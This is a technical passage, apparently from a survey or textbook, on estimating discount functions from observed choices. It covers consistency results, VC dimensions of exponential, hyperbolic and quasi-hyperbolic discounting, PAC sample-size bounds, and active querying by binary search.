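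Theorem 2 states that this estimator is consistent, again for a closed class of locally strict preferences. The analyst draws the plans at random and independently, from a distribution that reaches every region of plans and almost never produces a tie. The probability that the agent chooses the plan it prefers must be above one half. The theorem assumes nothing else about mistakes, so they may be common for some pairs and rare for others, and the analyst doesn't need to know their probabilities. Standard models of discrete choice are more restrictive, since they usually add random noise to utility in a way that doesn't depend on the pair.

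The proof compares how often each preference agrees with the agent's choices. Suppose the agent errs 40 per cent of the time, and a rival preference differs from the true one on a tenth of random questions. The true preference agrees with 60 per cent of choices. The rival agrees with 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58 per cent, because on the disputed questions it matches the agent's choice only when the agent errs. In general, the true preference's lead equals the share of questions in dispute multiplied by the average of q(x, y) − q(y, x) over those questions, where x is the plan that the agent prefers and q(x, y) is the probability that it chooses x over y. In the example, the lead is 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.02. The lead is always positive, and with enough data the observed shares are close enough to the true ones that the true preference also leads in the data.

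If the class of preferences is very flexible, the estimator could fail by fitting the mistakes as well. For many common sets of alternatives, every finite record of choices, errors included, has some locally strict preference that fits it perfectly. Closedness again excludes the erratic preferences that would make this possible. The rate of convergence depends on the VC dimension of the class, which measures its flexibility.

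The one-half requirement still rules out some realistic behaviour. If a person would rather save but usually spends the money, the estimator counts the saving as the mistake. At best it recovers the preference the person acts on most of the time, which may not be the one they endorse.

### Discounted utility with bounds

The first of two applications to choice over time uses the discounted-utility formula U(x) = Σ D(t)·u(xₜ), with no assumption about the shape of D. Instead, Chambers and colleagues bound the utility function and the weights. For any amounts x < y,

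a(y − x) ≤ u(y) − u(x) ≤ b(y − x), with 0 < a < b,

and every weight D(t) lies between a small positive number ε and 1. The bounds on u keep marginal utility, the value of a little more money, between a and b.

The lower bound a preserves local strictness. Without it, the class could contain a sequence of utility functions with slopes of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on between 40 and 60. Their limit is flat over that range, which creates the thick band of indifference the theorem must exclude. The upper bound b preserves continuity. Without it, successive utility functions could rise by 10 between 50 and 51, then between 50 and 50.1, and so on, and their limit would jump at 50.

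The bounds on the weights serve a similar purpose. The convention D(0) = 1 prevents the weights from all being zero, which would allow total indifference, a preference that fits any record. A positive minimum also ensures that every date matters to the agent. An agent that cared only about today's payoff would reveal nothing about u except that it prefers more to less. The upper limit of 1 keeps total utility from growing without bound along a sequence of preferences. The weights need not decline, so D(2) may exceed D(1).

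Under these bounds both theorems apply, and the analyst can recover the weights as well as the preference. If a compact set of parameters contains exactly one value for each preference, the parameters converge whenever the preferences do. Fixing D(0) = 1 and the scale and origin of u gives such a set, because additive representations are unique once these are fixed. The estimated D(t) then approaches the true weight at every date.

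The bounds exclude some ordinary utility functions. The slope of √x is infinite at zero and approaches zero for large amounts, so no choice of a and b works for all amounts. If the analyst offers only payoffs between 1 and 10,000, the slope stays between 0.005 and 0.5 and the function satisfies the bounds. But then the analyst can't learn anything about plans with a payoff of zero without extrapolating.

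### Assuming only that more, sooner is better

The second application drops the discounted-utility formula. Chambers and colleagues assume that the agent strictly prefers x to y whenever x has paid out more in total by every date:

x₀ + … + xₖ > y₀ + … + yₖ for every k.

For example, the agent must prefer (50, 30, 20) to (40, 35, 20), because the first stream's running totals (50, 80 and 100) are higher in every period than the second's (40, 75 and 95). The assumption does not determine whether the agent prefers (30, 10, 80) or (50, 50, 10), which pays more at first but less overall, so the analyst must learn this from the agent's choices.

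The inequality must be strict at every date for the class to be closed. In a sequence of agents who care less and less about the last date, each agent strictly prefers (50, 50) to (50, 49), but the two plans tie in the limit. The limiting preference still ranks (51, 50), whose running totals are both larger, above (50, 49). Ordinary transitivity may not survive in the limit either, so the class requires only a weaker form that does: if x ≽ y, y ≻ z and z ≽ w, then x ≽ w.

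"More, sooner is better" is a stronger assumption than it may seem, because it leaves little room for wanting to spread money out. It ranks the plan (100, 1) above (50, 50) because its running totals, 100 and 101, are higher than 50 and 100. Yet an exponential agent with δ = 0.9 and utility √x values the plans at 10.9 and 13.4, so it chooses (50, 50). This agent is impatient in the usual sense, but no preference in the class fits its choice. If utility is linear, the problem disappears for any decreasing D.

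An analyst who wants to include such agents can make a weaker assumption. Chambers and colleagues show that their theorems also hold if the agent only has to prefer a plan that pays more at every date. They state this result for bundles of goods, but the analyst can treat the payment at each date as a separate good. The class then includes the square-root agent and an agent whose value for one payoff depends on the others. Chambers and colleagues also mention a time-neutral alternative, under which the agent must prefer x to y if some reordering of x's payoffs is larger than y at every date. This would require preferring (20, 60) to (50, 10), but an agent with linear utility and δ = 0.5 prefers (50, 10).

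### Testing exponential discounting without assuming it

These results let an analyst test exponential discounting without assuming it in the estimation. The analyst fits preferences from a broad class that includes exponential discounting. If the agent discounts exponentially, the estimates converge to an exponential preference, even if no estimate from finite data is itself exponential. If they converge to something else, the agent does not discount exponentially, and the analyst can measure the size of the departure.

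With three dates, an exponential agent ranks (c, x, y) against (c, x′, y′) the same way as (x, y, c) against (x′, y′, c), because moving x, y, x′ and y′ one period earlier multiplies their discounted values by a common factor. A quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.7, δ = 0.95 and linear utility prefers (10, 10, 115) to (10, 100, 10) but prefers (100, 10, 10) to (10, 115, 10). Both preferences are strict, so any estimate close enough to the truth reproduces this reversal, even if the analyst never asked the agent to make either choice.

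If the agent makes no mistakes, the analyst can also test for exponential discounting more directly. The exponential preferences that satisfy the bounds a, b and ε form a closed class. If some exponential preference in this class fitted the data at every stage, one of them would fit the entire infinite record, and it would have to be the agent's true preference. So if the agent's preference lies in the broader class but is not exponential, after some finite number of questions no exponential preference within the bounds will explain all of the agent's choices. The analyst cannot say in advance how many questions this takes. No finite record can confirm exponential discounting, since an agent could depart from it by less than the data can detect.

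When the agent makes mistakes, one fitted preference is not enough to test a hypothesis about the true preference. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2024), in *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations*, point out that other preferences fit the same data, and some may belong to the hypothesised class while others do not. The analyst needs a bound on how far any of them can be from the truth. Suppose the estimates are D(1) = 0.80 and D(2) = 0.76, and each is within 0.02 of the truth with high probability. Exponential discounting requires D(2) = D(1)². Within these bounds, D(1)² is at most 0.82² ≈ 0.67 and D(2) is at least 0.74, so the analyst can reject exponential discounting. If the estimate of D(2) were 0.68, the true value could be 0.66, and the analyst could not reject it.

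Gauthier and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general test. The probability that it rejects a true hypothesis is at most a chosen level, and the probability that it rejects a false one approaches 1 as the data grow. They develop the test for purchases at varying prices and write that it also applies to pairwise comparisons.

### Recovering utility functions and later extensions

The estimated preference can converge even if the parameters used to describe it do not. When each option is a single dated reward, δ = 0.9 with utility x represents the same preference as δ = 0.81 with utility x². An analyst could alternate between these two descriptions after each new choice, so the reported δ would never settle even if the estimated preference were exactly right.

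Utility functions can also converge to one that misrepresents the true preference, even when each estimate represents it perfectly. *Recovering utility*, the later paper by Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, gives an example in which the utilities flatten towards a constant. The functions 1 + x/k do this as k grows for an agent that prefers more money. Each ranks all amounts correctly, but their limit is 1 everywhere. For choice under uncertainty, the paper rules this out by setting the utility of the smallest amount to 0 and of the largest to 1. Under its other conditions, utilities then converge whenever preferences do.

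Another of its theorems covers noisy choices between plans, which are lists of amounts that could be payments at different dates. It measures each plan's utility by the constant payment that the agent considers equally good. Estimates of these values converge if small changes in a plan can change the values only by a limited amount, or if multiplying all payoffs by the same factor never changes the agent's ranking. Power utility has the second property, so the theorem covers the square-root agent without any bound on marginal utility. However, it requires the probability of a correct choice to stay above some fixed level greater than one half, even when two plans are almost equally good, whereas Theorem 2 allows that probability to approach one half.

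*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) extends these ideas to purchases at changing prices and shows that estimated utilities converge when only finitely many bundles occur. The observations do not have to be independent if their long-run pattern is stable, an assumption that suits records of one household over time better than random sampling does. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) examines when a finite set of comparisons fits a convex preference, which for payment plans means a taste for averaging plans. Such a fit does not establish convergence, but it tells an analyst whether the data permit the convexity restriction.

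Some conclusions do not require the estimates to converge to one preference. In *Empirical welfare economics*, Chambers and Echenique (2025) use people's past choices to ask whether an allocation could be efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. They show that an allocation is efficient for some utilities consistent with the data exactly when it is efficient for an incomplete ranking built from the observed choices and convexity.

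## How many observed choices are enough to predict new ones

Consistent estimates approach the true preference as choices accumulate, but an analyst planning a study needs to know how many choices to collect. In PAC learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, the goal is to find a number of choices that is enough whatever questions the agent faces.

Pairs of plans (x, y) are drawn independently from a source that the analyst neither controls nor knows. For now, the agent makes no mistakes, so it chooses x whenever it likes x at least as much as y. After n choices, the analyst guesses a preference from a model, which is a set of candidate preferences, such as all exponential ones. The error of the guess is the share of new pairs from the same source on which it disagrees with the true preference. The model is PAC learnable if, for every ε and η, some finite number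 of choices keeps the error below ε with probability at least 1 − η, whichever preference in the model the agent has and whatever the source.

With two dates and linear utility, a sufficient number of choices is easy to calculate. Suppose every question offers c now or 100 next year, so the agent waits when δ is at least c/100. The analyst guesses any δ that fits the answers. A guess that is too high gives wrong predictions only for questions whose threshold c/100 lies between the true δ and the guess. Consider the interval that extends upward from the true δ until it contains thresholds with total probability ε. If any observed question has its threshold in this interval, the agent took the money now, which rules out every δ above that threshold and keeps the error below ε. The probability that none of the n questions has its threshold in the interval is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The same reasoning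 applies to guesses that are too low, so the analyst fails with probability at most 2(1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error of ε = 0.05 and a failure probability of η = 0.05, 72 choices are enough, whatever the distribution of c.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

With more dates, δ no longer has a single threshold for each question. Consider these two questions about three dates a year apart:

- 50 now, or 100 next year
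- 30 now and 160 in two years, or 160 next year

An exponential agent with linear utility waits for the 100 if δ is at least 0.5. It takes the 160 next year if δ is between 0.25 and 0.75, the 30 now if δ is lower, and the larger total if δ is higher. As δ rises from 0 to 1, the agent therefore gives all four possible combinations of answers.

A model shatters a set of questions if, for every possible pattern of answers, some preference in the model produces it. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of questions that the model shatters. One shattered set of n questions is enough to show that the dimension is at least n. Showing that it is below n requires finding, for every set of n questions, a pattern of answers that no preference in the model produces. In 1989, Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved that, under a technical condition that the models below satisfy,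 a model is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

The reason is that a model with few answer patterns has few ways to mislead the analyst. Suppose a preference fits all n observed choices but errs on more than ε of new ones. Imagine drawing n further choices. Once n is at least 8/ε, this preference gets at least εn/2 of them wrong with probability at least one half. Now shuffle the 2n choices between the two batches. The chance that all of the errors land in the second batch is at most 2^(−εn/2). Preferences that give the same answers to all 2n questions make the same errors, so it is enough to add up this chance over the distinct answer patterns. If the model can produce at most S patterns on 2n questions, the analyst is misled with probability at most

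2 · S · 2^(−εn/2).

If the model can produce every pattern, S is 2^(2n) and the bound is useless. But if the model has finite VC dimension d, S grows no faster than a degree-d polynomial in n, so the last factor brings the bound toward zero as n grows.

Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, summarise the resulting sample sizes. Up to a constant factor, an analyst who picks any preference in the model that fits the data needs at most

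(1/ε) · (d · log(1/ε) + log(1/η))

choices. Halving ε roughly doubles this number, while making η ten times smaller adds only a fixed amount for a given ε. The best possible method needs (1/ε) · (d + log(1/η)), again up to a constant.

Steve Hanneke proved this optimal rate in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015), using a majority vote among predictors trained on overlapping parts of the data. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, showed that bagging, a much older and simpler voting method, achieves it too. Voting may predict choices well without giving an estimate of δ, because the majority answers of several exponential preferences need not match those of any single exponential preference. For some models, any method that must choose one preference from the model needs the extra factor log(1/ε).

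### The origin of the method in choice under uncertainty

Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, applied this approach to preferences over pairs. They assume an agent who values money linearly and chooses between bets whose payoffs depend on the state of the world. They motivate the VC dimension with a story about a theorist who designs an experiment to support her own theory and a journal editor who distrusts her. If her theory shatters the questions she chose, no answers could have refuted it. If she asks more questions than the VC dimension, the editor knows that some possible answers would have refuted the theory.

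The VC dimension differs greatly across three theories of choice under uncertainty. Under expected utility, the agent assigns a probability to each state, and the VC dimension grows linearly with the number of states. Under Choquet expected utility, the agent's weights on events need not add up as probabilities do, and the dimension grows at least exponentially. With 10 states, 11 questions are enough to make expected utility refutable, but Choquet expected utility requires more than 250. With 20 states, it requires more than 180,000. Under max–min expected utility, the agent considers a set of probability distributions and judges each bet by the one that gives it the lowest expected utility. The dimension is infinite with three or more states, so the theory is not PAC learnable.

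Expected utility with S states has dimension S − 1, not S as Basu and Echenique state, though both figures grow linearly in S. With two states, the agent has a single free probability, and each answer changes at most once as that probability rises from 0 to 1. Two questions therefore allow at most three of the four answer patterns, so the dimension cannot be 2.

The size of a finite VC dimension affects how much data the analyst needs, but not what happens in the limit. In *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness*, Ellis and Neff (2026) discuss Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a model can fit answers generated by coin flips. For a model with yes-or-no answers and finite VC dimension, this falls to zero as the sample grows. By this measure, expected utility and the more general Choquet model are equally restrictive in the limit, and they differ only in finite samples.

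Chase and Prasad applied the method to time preferences, building on a first version of the work, *Learnability and Models of Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2018). Dates replace states, and discount weights replace probabilities. Chase and Prasad also assume linear utility.

### Arbitrary decreasing discount functions

Suppose the analyst assumes only that D(t) decreases. For each date t from 1 to T−1, the analyst offers the agent 90 at date t−1 or 100 at date t. The agent waits if D(t) is at least 0.9 times D(t−1). We can produce any list of answers by setting D(0) = 1, then D(t) = 0.95·D(t−1) wherever the agent waits and D(t) = 0.8·D(t−1) wherever it does not. The resulting function always decreases, so the model shatters these T−1 questions. This is Chase and Prasad's construction with numbers filled in.

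The upper bound, T+1, comes from Basu and Echenique. Each question can be written as the difference f = x − y, a point in T-dimensional space, and the agent takes x when the discounted sum of f is at least zero. By Radon's theorem, any T+2 such points split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. A point in the overlap is an average of points from the first group and also an average of points from the second. If the agent took x throughout one group and y throughout the other, the discounted sum at that point would have to be both at least zero and less than zero, so no discount function can produce this pattern.

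The dimension therefore lies between T−1 and T+1, and it is exactly T−1 under the convention D(0) = 1. Take any T questions. If their differences are linearly independent, some combination c₁f¹ + … + c_T f^T equals the plan (1, 0, …, 0), which is worth 1. The agent then cannot choose y in every question with a positive coefficient and x in the rest, because those choices would make the combination worth at most zero. If the differences are not independent, some combination with at least one positive coefficient equals the zero plan, and the same pattern of choices would give that plan a negative value, which is impossible. In both cases the agent cannot produce one pattern of answers, so the model cannot shatter T questions.

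### Exponential discounting

For an exponential agent, the discounted value of the difference f is a polynomial in δ:

P(δ) = f₀ + f₁δ + f₂δ² + … + f_{T−1}δ^{T−1}.

In the two questions about three dates, the polynomials are 100δ − 50 and −160δ² + 160δ − 30. The agent's answer depends only on whether P(δ) is negative. A polynomial of degree T−1 that is not zero everywhere has at most T−1 roots, so as δ rises from 0 to 1 the answer to one question changes at most T−1 times. With n questions, there are at most n(T−1) changes, and so at most n(T−1) + 1 patterns of answers. To shatter the questions, the family needs all 2ⁿ patterns, which requires

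2ⁿ ≤ n(T−1) + 1.

The left side doubles with each extra question, while the right side grows only in proportion to n, so the largest possible n grows like log₂T. With T = 3, the inequality holds for two questions but not for three, because three questions have eight possible answer patterns and the agent can produce at most seven.

Chase and Prasad prove that the dimension does grow this fast by listing all 2ⁿ patterns of answers so that each differs from the next in a single answer. For two questions, writing 1 for "take x" and 0 for "take y", one such list is 00, 01, 11, 10. They then choose an increasing sequence of values of δ, one for each change from one pattern to the next, and give the polynomial for question k a root at each value where answer k changes. As δ rises, the agent's answers go through every pattern in the list.

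Any polynomial of degree T−1 or less corresponds to some pair of plans, because its coefficients are differences in payoffs. The construction therefore works as long as no answer changes more than T−1 times. When n = log₂(T−1), the whole path has T−2 steps, so no answer can change more often than that, and the dimension is at least log₂(T−1).

Using balanced Gray codes, which are paths that spread the changes almost evenly over the answers, closes most of the remaining gap. With five questions, such a path has 31 steps and no answer changes more than eight times, so 11 dates are enough to shatter five questions. The inequality rules out six, so the dimension at T = 11 is exactly 5. In the same way, it is exactly 9 at T = 101 and 13 at T = 1001.

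With T ≤ 5 dates, assuming exponential discounting doesn't make the model any less flexible in this sense. The exponential family has only one parameter, but its dimension is T−1, the same as for arbitrary decreasing weights. The advantage of the exponential assumption starts at six dates and then grows quickly.

### Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting

With hyperbolic weights 1/(1+kt), multiplying the value of a plan by (1+k)(1+2k)…(1+(T−1)k) gives a polynomial in k of degree at most T−1. This product is positive, so multiplying by it does not change any choice. The upper bound is therefore the same as for exponential discounting.

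The lower bound requires the analyst to be able to build every polynomial of degree T−1 or less from payoff differences. At k = −1/t, every term except the one for date t is zero. If a combination is zero for every k, then fₜ = 0 at each date after 0, and so f₀ = 0 as well. The T terms are therefore linearly independent and generate all the polynomials the path construction needs. The hyperbolic family has the same dimension as the exponential one.

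Chase and Prasad prove a more general result. If the weights are polynomials of degree at most d in a private parameter, the VC dimension grows no faster than log₂d, however many dates there are. The analyst must know the polynomials but need not know the parameter. The low degree matters more than the number of parameters, since some models with a single parameter have infinite VC dimension, as Basu and Echenique note.

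The quasi-hyperbolic family has two parameters, β and δ. Chase and Prasad count its answer patterns by fixing δ and varying β, and they allow n extra patterns for each pattern that occurs at β = 1. But two values of δ can give the same answers at β = 1 and different ones at lower β, so this count may leave some patterns out. Counting regions in the (β, δ) plane is safer.

The value of a difference f is f₀ + β·G(δ), where G(δ) = f₁δ + … + f_{T−1}δ^{T−1}. The agent is indifferent along the curve β = −f₀/G(δ), and its answer can change only across this curve. The number of patterns of answers to n questions is therefore at most the number of regions into which the n curves divide the square where β and δ lie between 0 and 1. Tiny changes to the payoffs can remove ties and coincidences without losing any pattern, so we can assume that every f₀ is nonzero, that the curves are never tangent to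 each other, and that no three meet at one point.

Now move from δ = 0 to δ = 1. Near δ = 0, later payoffs have almost no weight, so there is one region. A new region can appear in only two ways:

- A curve enters the square through the edge β = 1. This requires f₀ + G(δ) = 0, which happens at most T−1 times for each curve.
- Two curves cross. After division by δ, the condition for a crossing is a polynomial equation of degree T−2, so each pair of curves crosses at most T−2 times.

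The total is at most 1 + n(T−1) + n(n−1)(T−2)/2. This bound grows only like n²T, so the dimension still grows like log₂T, as Chase and Prasad concluded. The dimension cannot be smaller than in the exponential family, because β can be arbitrarily close to 1.

| Discount family, linear utility | Largest n must satisfy | T = 11 | T = 101 | T = 1001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential or hyperbolic | 2ⁿ ≤ n(T−1) + 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
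| Quasi-hyperbolic | 2ⁿ ≤ 1 + n(T−1) + n(n−1)(T−2)/2 | at most 8 | at most 13 | at most 17 |
| Any decreasing function | n ≤ T−1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

### From dimensions to numbers of choices

The bound 2 · S · 2^(−εn/2) turns these counts into sample sizes. Under exponential discounting, S is at most 2n(T−1) + 1, so with ε = η = 0.05, about 770 choices are enough for 11 dates and about 1,050 for 1,001 dates. For arbitrary decreasing weights, the same bound gives about 4,600 choices for 11 dates and about 450,000 for 1,001 dates.

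These figures are guarantees for the worst possible source, and most analysts would need far fewer choices. But the families do differ in how many choices they require. Suppose there are 1,001 dates, and the source repeatedly draws, with equal probability, from the 1,000 questions of the form "90 at date t−1 or 100 at date t". If D is arbitrary, the answer at one date gives no information about the answer at another, and the analyst can only guess on questions that have not yet come up. To get the error down to 5 per cent, the analyst must see nine tenths of the questions, which takes about 2,300 draws. An exponential agent gives the same answer to all 1,000 questions, so one choice is enough.

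A small sample is of little use if finding a preference that fits it takes too long. Chase and Prasad show that all three parametric families are also learnable in polynomial time, meaning computing time grows no faster than some power of T, 1/ε and 1/η. To fit the data, they solve a system of polynomial inequalities using an algorithm by Dima Grigoriev and Nicolai Vorobjov. With one parameter, a direct search also works. The analyst finds the roots of every question's polynomial, which divide the possible values of δ into at most n(T−1) + 1 intervals, and tests one value from each.

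### Unknown utility

All these bounds assume linear utility. Basu and Echenique observe that treating the utility function as unknown would raise the dimension of their models. In choice over time, an unrestricted utility function makes the dimension infinite, even with a known δ and only two dates.

Take amounts x₁ > y₁ > x₂ > y₂ > … > xₙ > yₙ > 0, and let question i be a choice between yᵢ now and xᵢ next period. With u(0) = 0, the agent waits when u(yᵢ) is at most δ·u(xᵢ). Choose any list of answers and build u from the largest amount down, starting with u(x₁) = 1. If the chosen answer to question i is to wait, let u(yᵢ) be half of δ·u(xᵢ). Otherwise, let u(yᵢ) be halfway between δ·u(xᵢ) and u(xᵢ). Then set u(xᵢ₊₁) slightly below u(yᵢ) and repeat. Utility falls with each smaller amount, so joining the points with straight lines gives an increasing function that produces the chosen answers.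 This works for any n, so the VC dimension is infinite.

The construction works even if the slope of u must stay between 0.5 and 1. Let δ = 0.9, and suppose the agent chooses between 90 now and 100 next period, between 45 now and 50 next period, and so on, with the amounts halving each time. Let u(90) = 67.5, three quarters of the amount. If u rises with slope 1 from 90 to 100, then u(100) = 77.5 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 77.5 = 69.75, so the agent waits. If it rises with slope 0.5, waiting is worth 65.25, so the agent takes the 90.

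The same two slopes determine the answer to each smaller question. Between one question and the next, a slope of about 0.72 or 0.78 brings u back to three quarters of the amount, so no answer affects another. Even a concave u can produce any pattern of answers if the questions are far enough apart in size.

If the dimension is infinite, no sample size works for every source of questions. For any sample size N, a source could draw with equal probability from 2N questions whose answers do not restrict one another. After N choices, at least half of these questions have not come up. If the agent's answers are as unpredictable as coin flips, the analyst would expect to get at least a quarter of new questions wrong.

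Yet Chambers and colleagues proved that estimates converge for discounted utility with slopes between fixed bounds. Their consistency theorem holds whatever the VC dimension, but how long convergence takes depends on the agent and the source, and nobody can bound it in advance for all sources.

Some restrictions make the dimension finite. If payoffs can take only M different values and the analyst knows D, the value of a plan is linear in the M unknown utilities, and the dimension is at most M. In a study that pays whole dollars up to 100, a finite number of observed choices is therefore enough in principle to predict new ones. A parametric form such as u(x) = x^r can reduce the dimension much further.

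### Agents that make mistakes

If the agent sometimes chooses the plan it likes less, the analyst needs more data. The error now has a floor, because even the true preference fails to predict mistakes, so the analyst aims to come within ε of the best error that the model allows. According to Ben-David and colleagues, the sample size that guarantees this is of order

(1/ε²) · (d + log(1/η)).

Halving ε now requires four times as many choices. However, the analyst no longer needs voting, because choosing the preference that contradicts the fewest choices achieves the best possible rate.

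A wrong model can raise the number of observations needed as much as mistakes do. Suppose the agent follows a fixed rule without error, but the rule lies outside the model, as when the analyst assumes exponential discounting and the agent discounts differently. Ben-David and colleagues find that the number of observations needed can then grow more slowly than 1/ε² if any two members of the model disagree on at most a fixed number of questions. Without such a limit, an earlier lower bound of order log(1/η)/ε² applies. This bound covers the exponential family, because two exponential preferences with different δ disagree on infinitely many pairs of plans. An analyst who knows nothing about the agent's actual rule therefore gains little from the absence of mistakes.

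All of these guarantees concern predictions. Chambers and colleagues also bound the number of choices needed to bring the estimated preference itself close to the true one. Let ρ be the permitted distance between the two. On average, the true preference agrees with more of the agent's choices than any rival does. Let g(ρ) be its smallest lead over rivals at least ρ away. If the VC dimension is finite, their Theorem 3 gives a sample size of order

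(1/g(ρ)²) · ln(1/η).

The constants in the proof are very large. For the exponential family with 11 dates, η = 0.05 and the lead of 0.02 from the earlier example of an agent that errs 40 per cent of the time, the explicit bound is about 890 million choices. If the analyst only had to decide between the two preferences in that example, about 650 choices would give the right answer 95 per cent of the time. The theorem shows how the required sample changes with accuracy, but the bound is too loose to help choose the size of an actual experiment.

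How fast g(ρ) shrinks as ρ falls depends on the questions and on the agent's pattern of mistakes. Suppose there are two dates, utility is linear, and each question offers c now or 100 next year, with c spread evenly between 0 and 100. Two discount factors that differ by ρ then imply different choices on a share ρ of the questions. If the agent always errs 40 per cent of the time, the lead is 0.2ρ and the bound grows like 1/ρ². If mistakes become more common as the two options get closer in value, with the error rate approaching 50 per cent at indifference, the lead may shrink like ρ², which makes the bound grow like 1/ρ⁴.

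For expected utility over lotteries with d prizes, Chambers and colleagues work out the rate when the lotteries are drawn uniformly at random. They assume that the probability of a correct choice exceeds one half by at least a constant times the utility difference raised to a power k. If error rates stay clear of one half, k can be 0. If the agent's accuracy declines in proportion to the utility difference, k is 1. The sample size is then of order

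(1/ρ^(8(d−1)+4k)) · ln(1/η).

The exponent in the bound depends on how likely two preferences are to disagree about a pair of lotteries. Two preferences at distance ρ disagree whenever one lottery falls in a certain small ball and the other falls in a second ball. Each ball has a radius proportional to ρ², so the probability that a lottery falls in it is proportional to ρ^(2(d−1)), and the probability that both lotteries fall in their respective balls is proportional to ρ^(4(d−1)). The agent's accuracy contributes a further factor of ρ^(2k), and Theorem 3 squares the product. With three prizes and k = 0, the exponent is 16, so halving the permitted distance multiplies the bound by 65,536. This is only an upper bound, and the proof counts just one small part of the region where the preferences disagree, so the number of choices actually needed may be much lower.

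### Accurate predictions with the wrong parameters

An analyst can predict well and still be wrong about δ, and when the lead g(ρ) is small, more data correct the error only slowly. Suppose 99 per cent of the questions offer 40 now or 100 next year, and the rest replace the 40 with an amount between 50 and 100. If the agent's δ is above 0.5 and utility is linear, any guess above 0.5 gives the wrong prediction on at most 1 per cent of questions, even when it is off by almost 0.5, and only one question in a hundred helps to correct it.

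In some models, such as those of choices between single dated payments with unknown utility, no amount of data reveals δ. With exponential discounting and utility x^r, these choices depend only on the ratio ln δ / r. Each choice changes at most once as this ratio varies, so the model has VC dimension 1 despite its two parameters. The argument for two dates therefore applies unchanged, and 72 choices are enough to predict 95 per cent of new ones with 95 per cent confidence. Different parameters can make the same predictions, which explains both the low VC dimension and the failure to identify δ.

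The guarantee also covers only questions from the same source as the data. If an adviser uses preferences learned from dated payments to choose between plans with several payments, the guarantee from 72 choices no longer applies, because r and δ then matter separately. An analyst who can choose the questions can ask ones that distinguish between the remaining candidates, instead of waiting for the source to supply them.

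## How many questions are needed when the analyst chooses them

When an analyst only observes choices, most of them add nothing to what earlier choices have shown. Suppose every question offers c now or 100 next year, with c spread evenly between 0 and 100. An analyst who already knows that δ lies between 0.88 and 0.92 can predict the answers to 96 per cent of these questions. Chase and Prasad study two ways to avoid this waste. In the first, pairs of plans still come from an unknown source, but the analyst decides which answers to request. In the second, the analyst invents the questions.

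### Requesting answers from a stream

Choosing which answers to request helps when pairs are easy to generate but answers are hard to get. In a method that Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published in 1994, the analyst keeps track of all preferences that fit the answers so far and requests an answer only if two of these preferences disagree about the new pair. If they all agree, the answer is already certain.

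In the two-date example, the analyst requests an answer only if the threshold c/100 lies closer to the true δ than every earlier threshold on the same side. The nth pair meets this condition with probability about 2/n, so the number of requests grows like 2·ln n. If the agent's δ is 0.5, the analyst needs answers to about eight of the 72 pairs that guarantee 95 per cent accuracy with 95 per cent confidence. With ten times as many pairs, the analyst would need four or five more answers.

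How many fewer questions the analyst needs depends on the source of the pairs, and the disagreement coefficient θ summarizes this dependence. For a given R, consider the group of all preferences that differ from the true one on at most a share R of pairs. A pair divides this group if two of its members rank the pair differently. θ is the largest value, over all R, of the probability of drawing such a pair divided by R. In the two-date example, the group consists of all discount factors within R of the true one, and the thresholds that divide it fill an interval of width 2R, so θ = 2. When θ is large, preferences that are all nearly right still disagree with one another about many pairs, so the analyst has to ask more questions.

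For a model with VC dimension d, the number of requests is at most of order

θ · log(1/ε) · (d · log θ + log(log(1/ε)/η)).

Chase and Prasad construct a source for which θ is 2 under exponential discounting with any number of dates. Since d grows like log₂T, the analyst needs on the order of log T · log(1/ε) answers for this source, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. Halving ε adds a roughly fixed number of answers but doubles the number of choices a passive analyst needs.

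Their source draws T−1 numbers independently and evenly between 0 and 1, then presents a pair of plans whose payoff-difference polynomial has these numbers as its roots. The agent's answer changes at each root, so two discount factors imply different answers when an odd number of roots lies between them. If the discount factors are a distance w apart, each root falls between them with probability w, and the probability of an odd number is

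[1 − (1 − 2w)^(T−1)] / 2.

Suppose T−1 is odd and R is below one half. This probability is then at most R exactly when w is at most

w* = [1 − (1 − 2R)^(1/(T−1))] / 2.

The group is therefore an interval that extends w* to either side of the true δ. A pair divides the group if at least one root lies in this interval. As long as the interval fits between 0 and 1, the probability of that is

1 − (1 − 2w*)^(T−1) = 1 − (1 − 2R) = 2R,

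and dividing by R gives 2. The ratio cannot be higher when the interval runs past 0 or 1, or when R is above one half.

When T−1 is even, Chase and Prasad's printed formula gives negative probabilities for small R. The correct probability is still 2R, because the total length of the group is still 2w*. The group can now include discount factors at the far end of the range, since an even number of roots may separate them from the true δ. This happens only when the interval around the true δ extends past 0 or 1, and the piece at the far end is exactly as long as the part cut off.

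Few real sources would look like this one. With three dates and roots at 0.2 and 0.6, the payoff differences are in the ratio 12 : −80 : 100, as when the agent chooses either 12 now plus 100 in two years or 80 next year. With more dates, the differences must still alternate in sign from each date to the next. As the discount factor varies, an exponential agent's choice between two single payments changes at most once, so with three or more dates this source never includes such a choice. Chase and Prasad do not know how to calculate θ for sources in general.

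### Searching for an indifference point

An analyst who chooses the questions can use binary search to estimate the discount factor δ, halving the range of possible values with each answer. Suppose an exponential agent has linear utility and a δ between 0.5 and 1. The analyst offers 75 now or 100 next period. If the agent waits, δ is at least 0.75, and the next offer is 87.50 now or 100 next period. If the agent takes the 75, δ is at most 0.75, and the next offer is 62.50 now or 100 next period.

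An agent with δ = 0.9 waits when the immediate offer is 75 or 87.50 and accepts when it is 93.75 or 90.63. After ten answers, the analyst knows that δ lies between 0.8999 and 0.9004, an interval of width 0.5/2¹⁰, or about 0.0005. Ten yes-or-no answers have only 1,024 possible patterns, so no method could guarantee a narrower interval.

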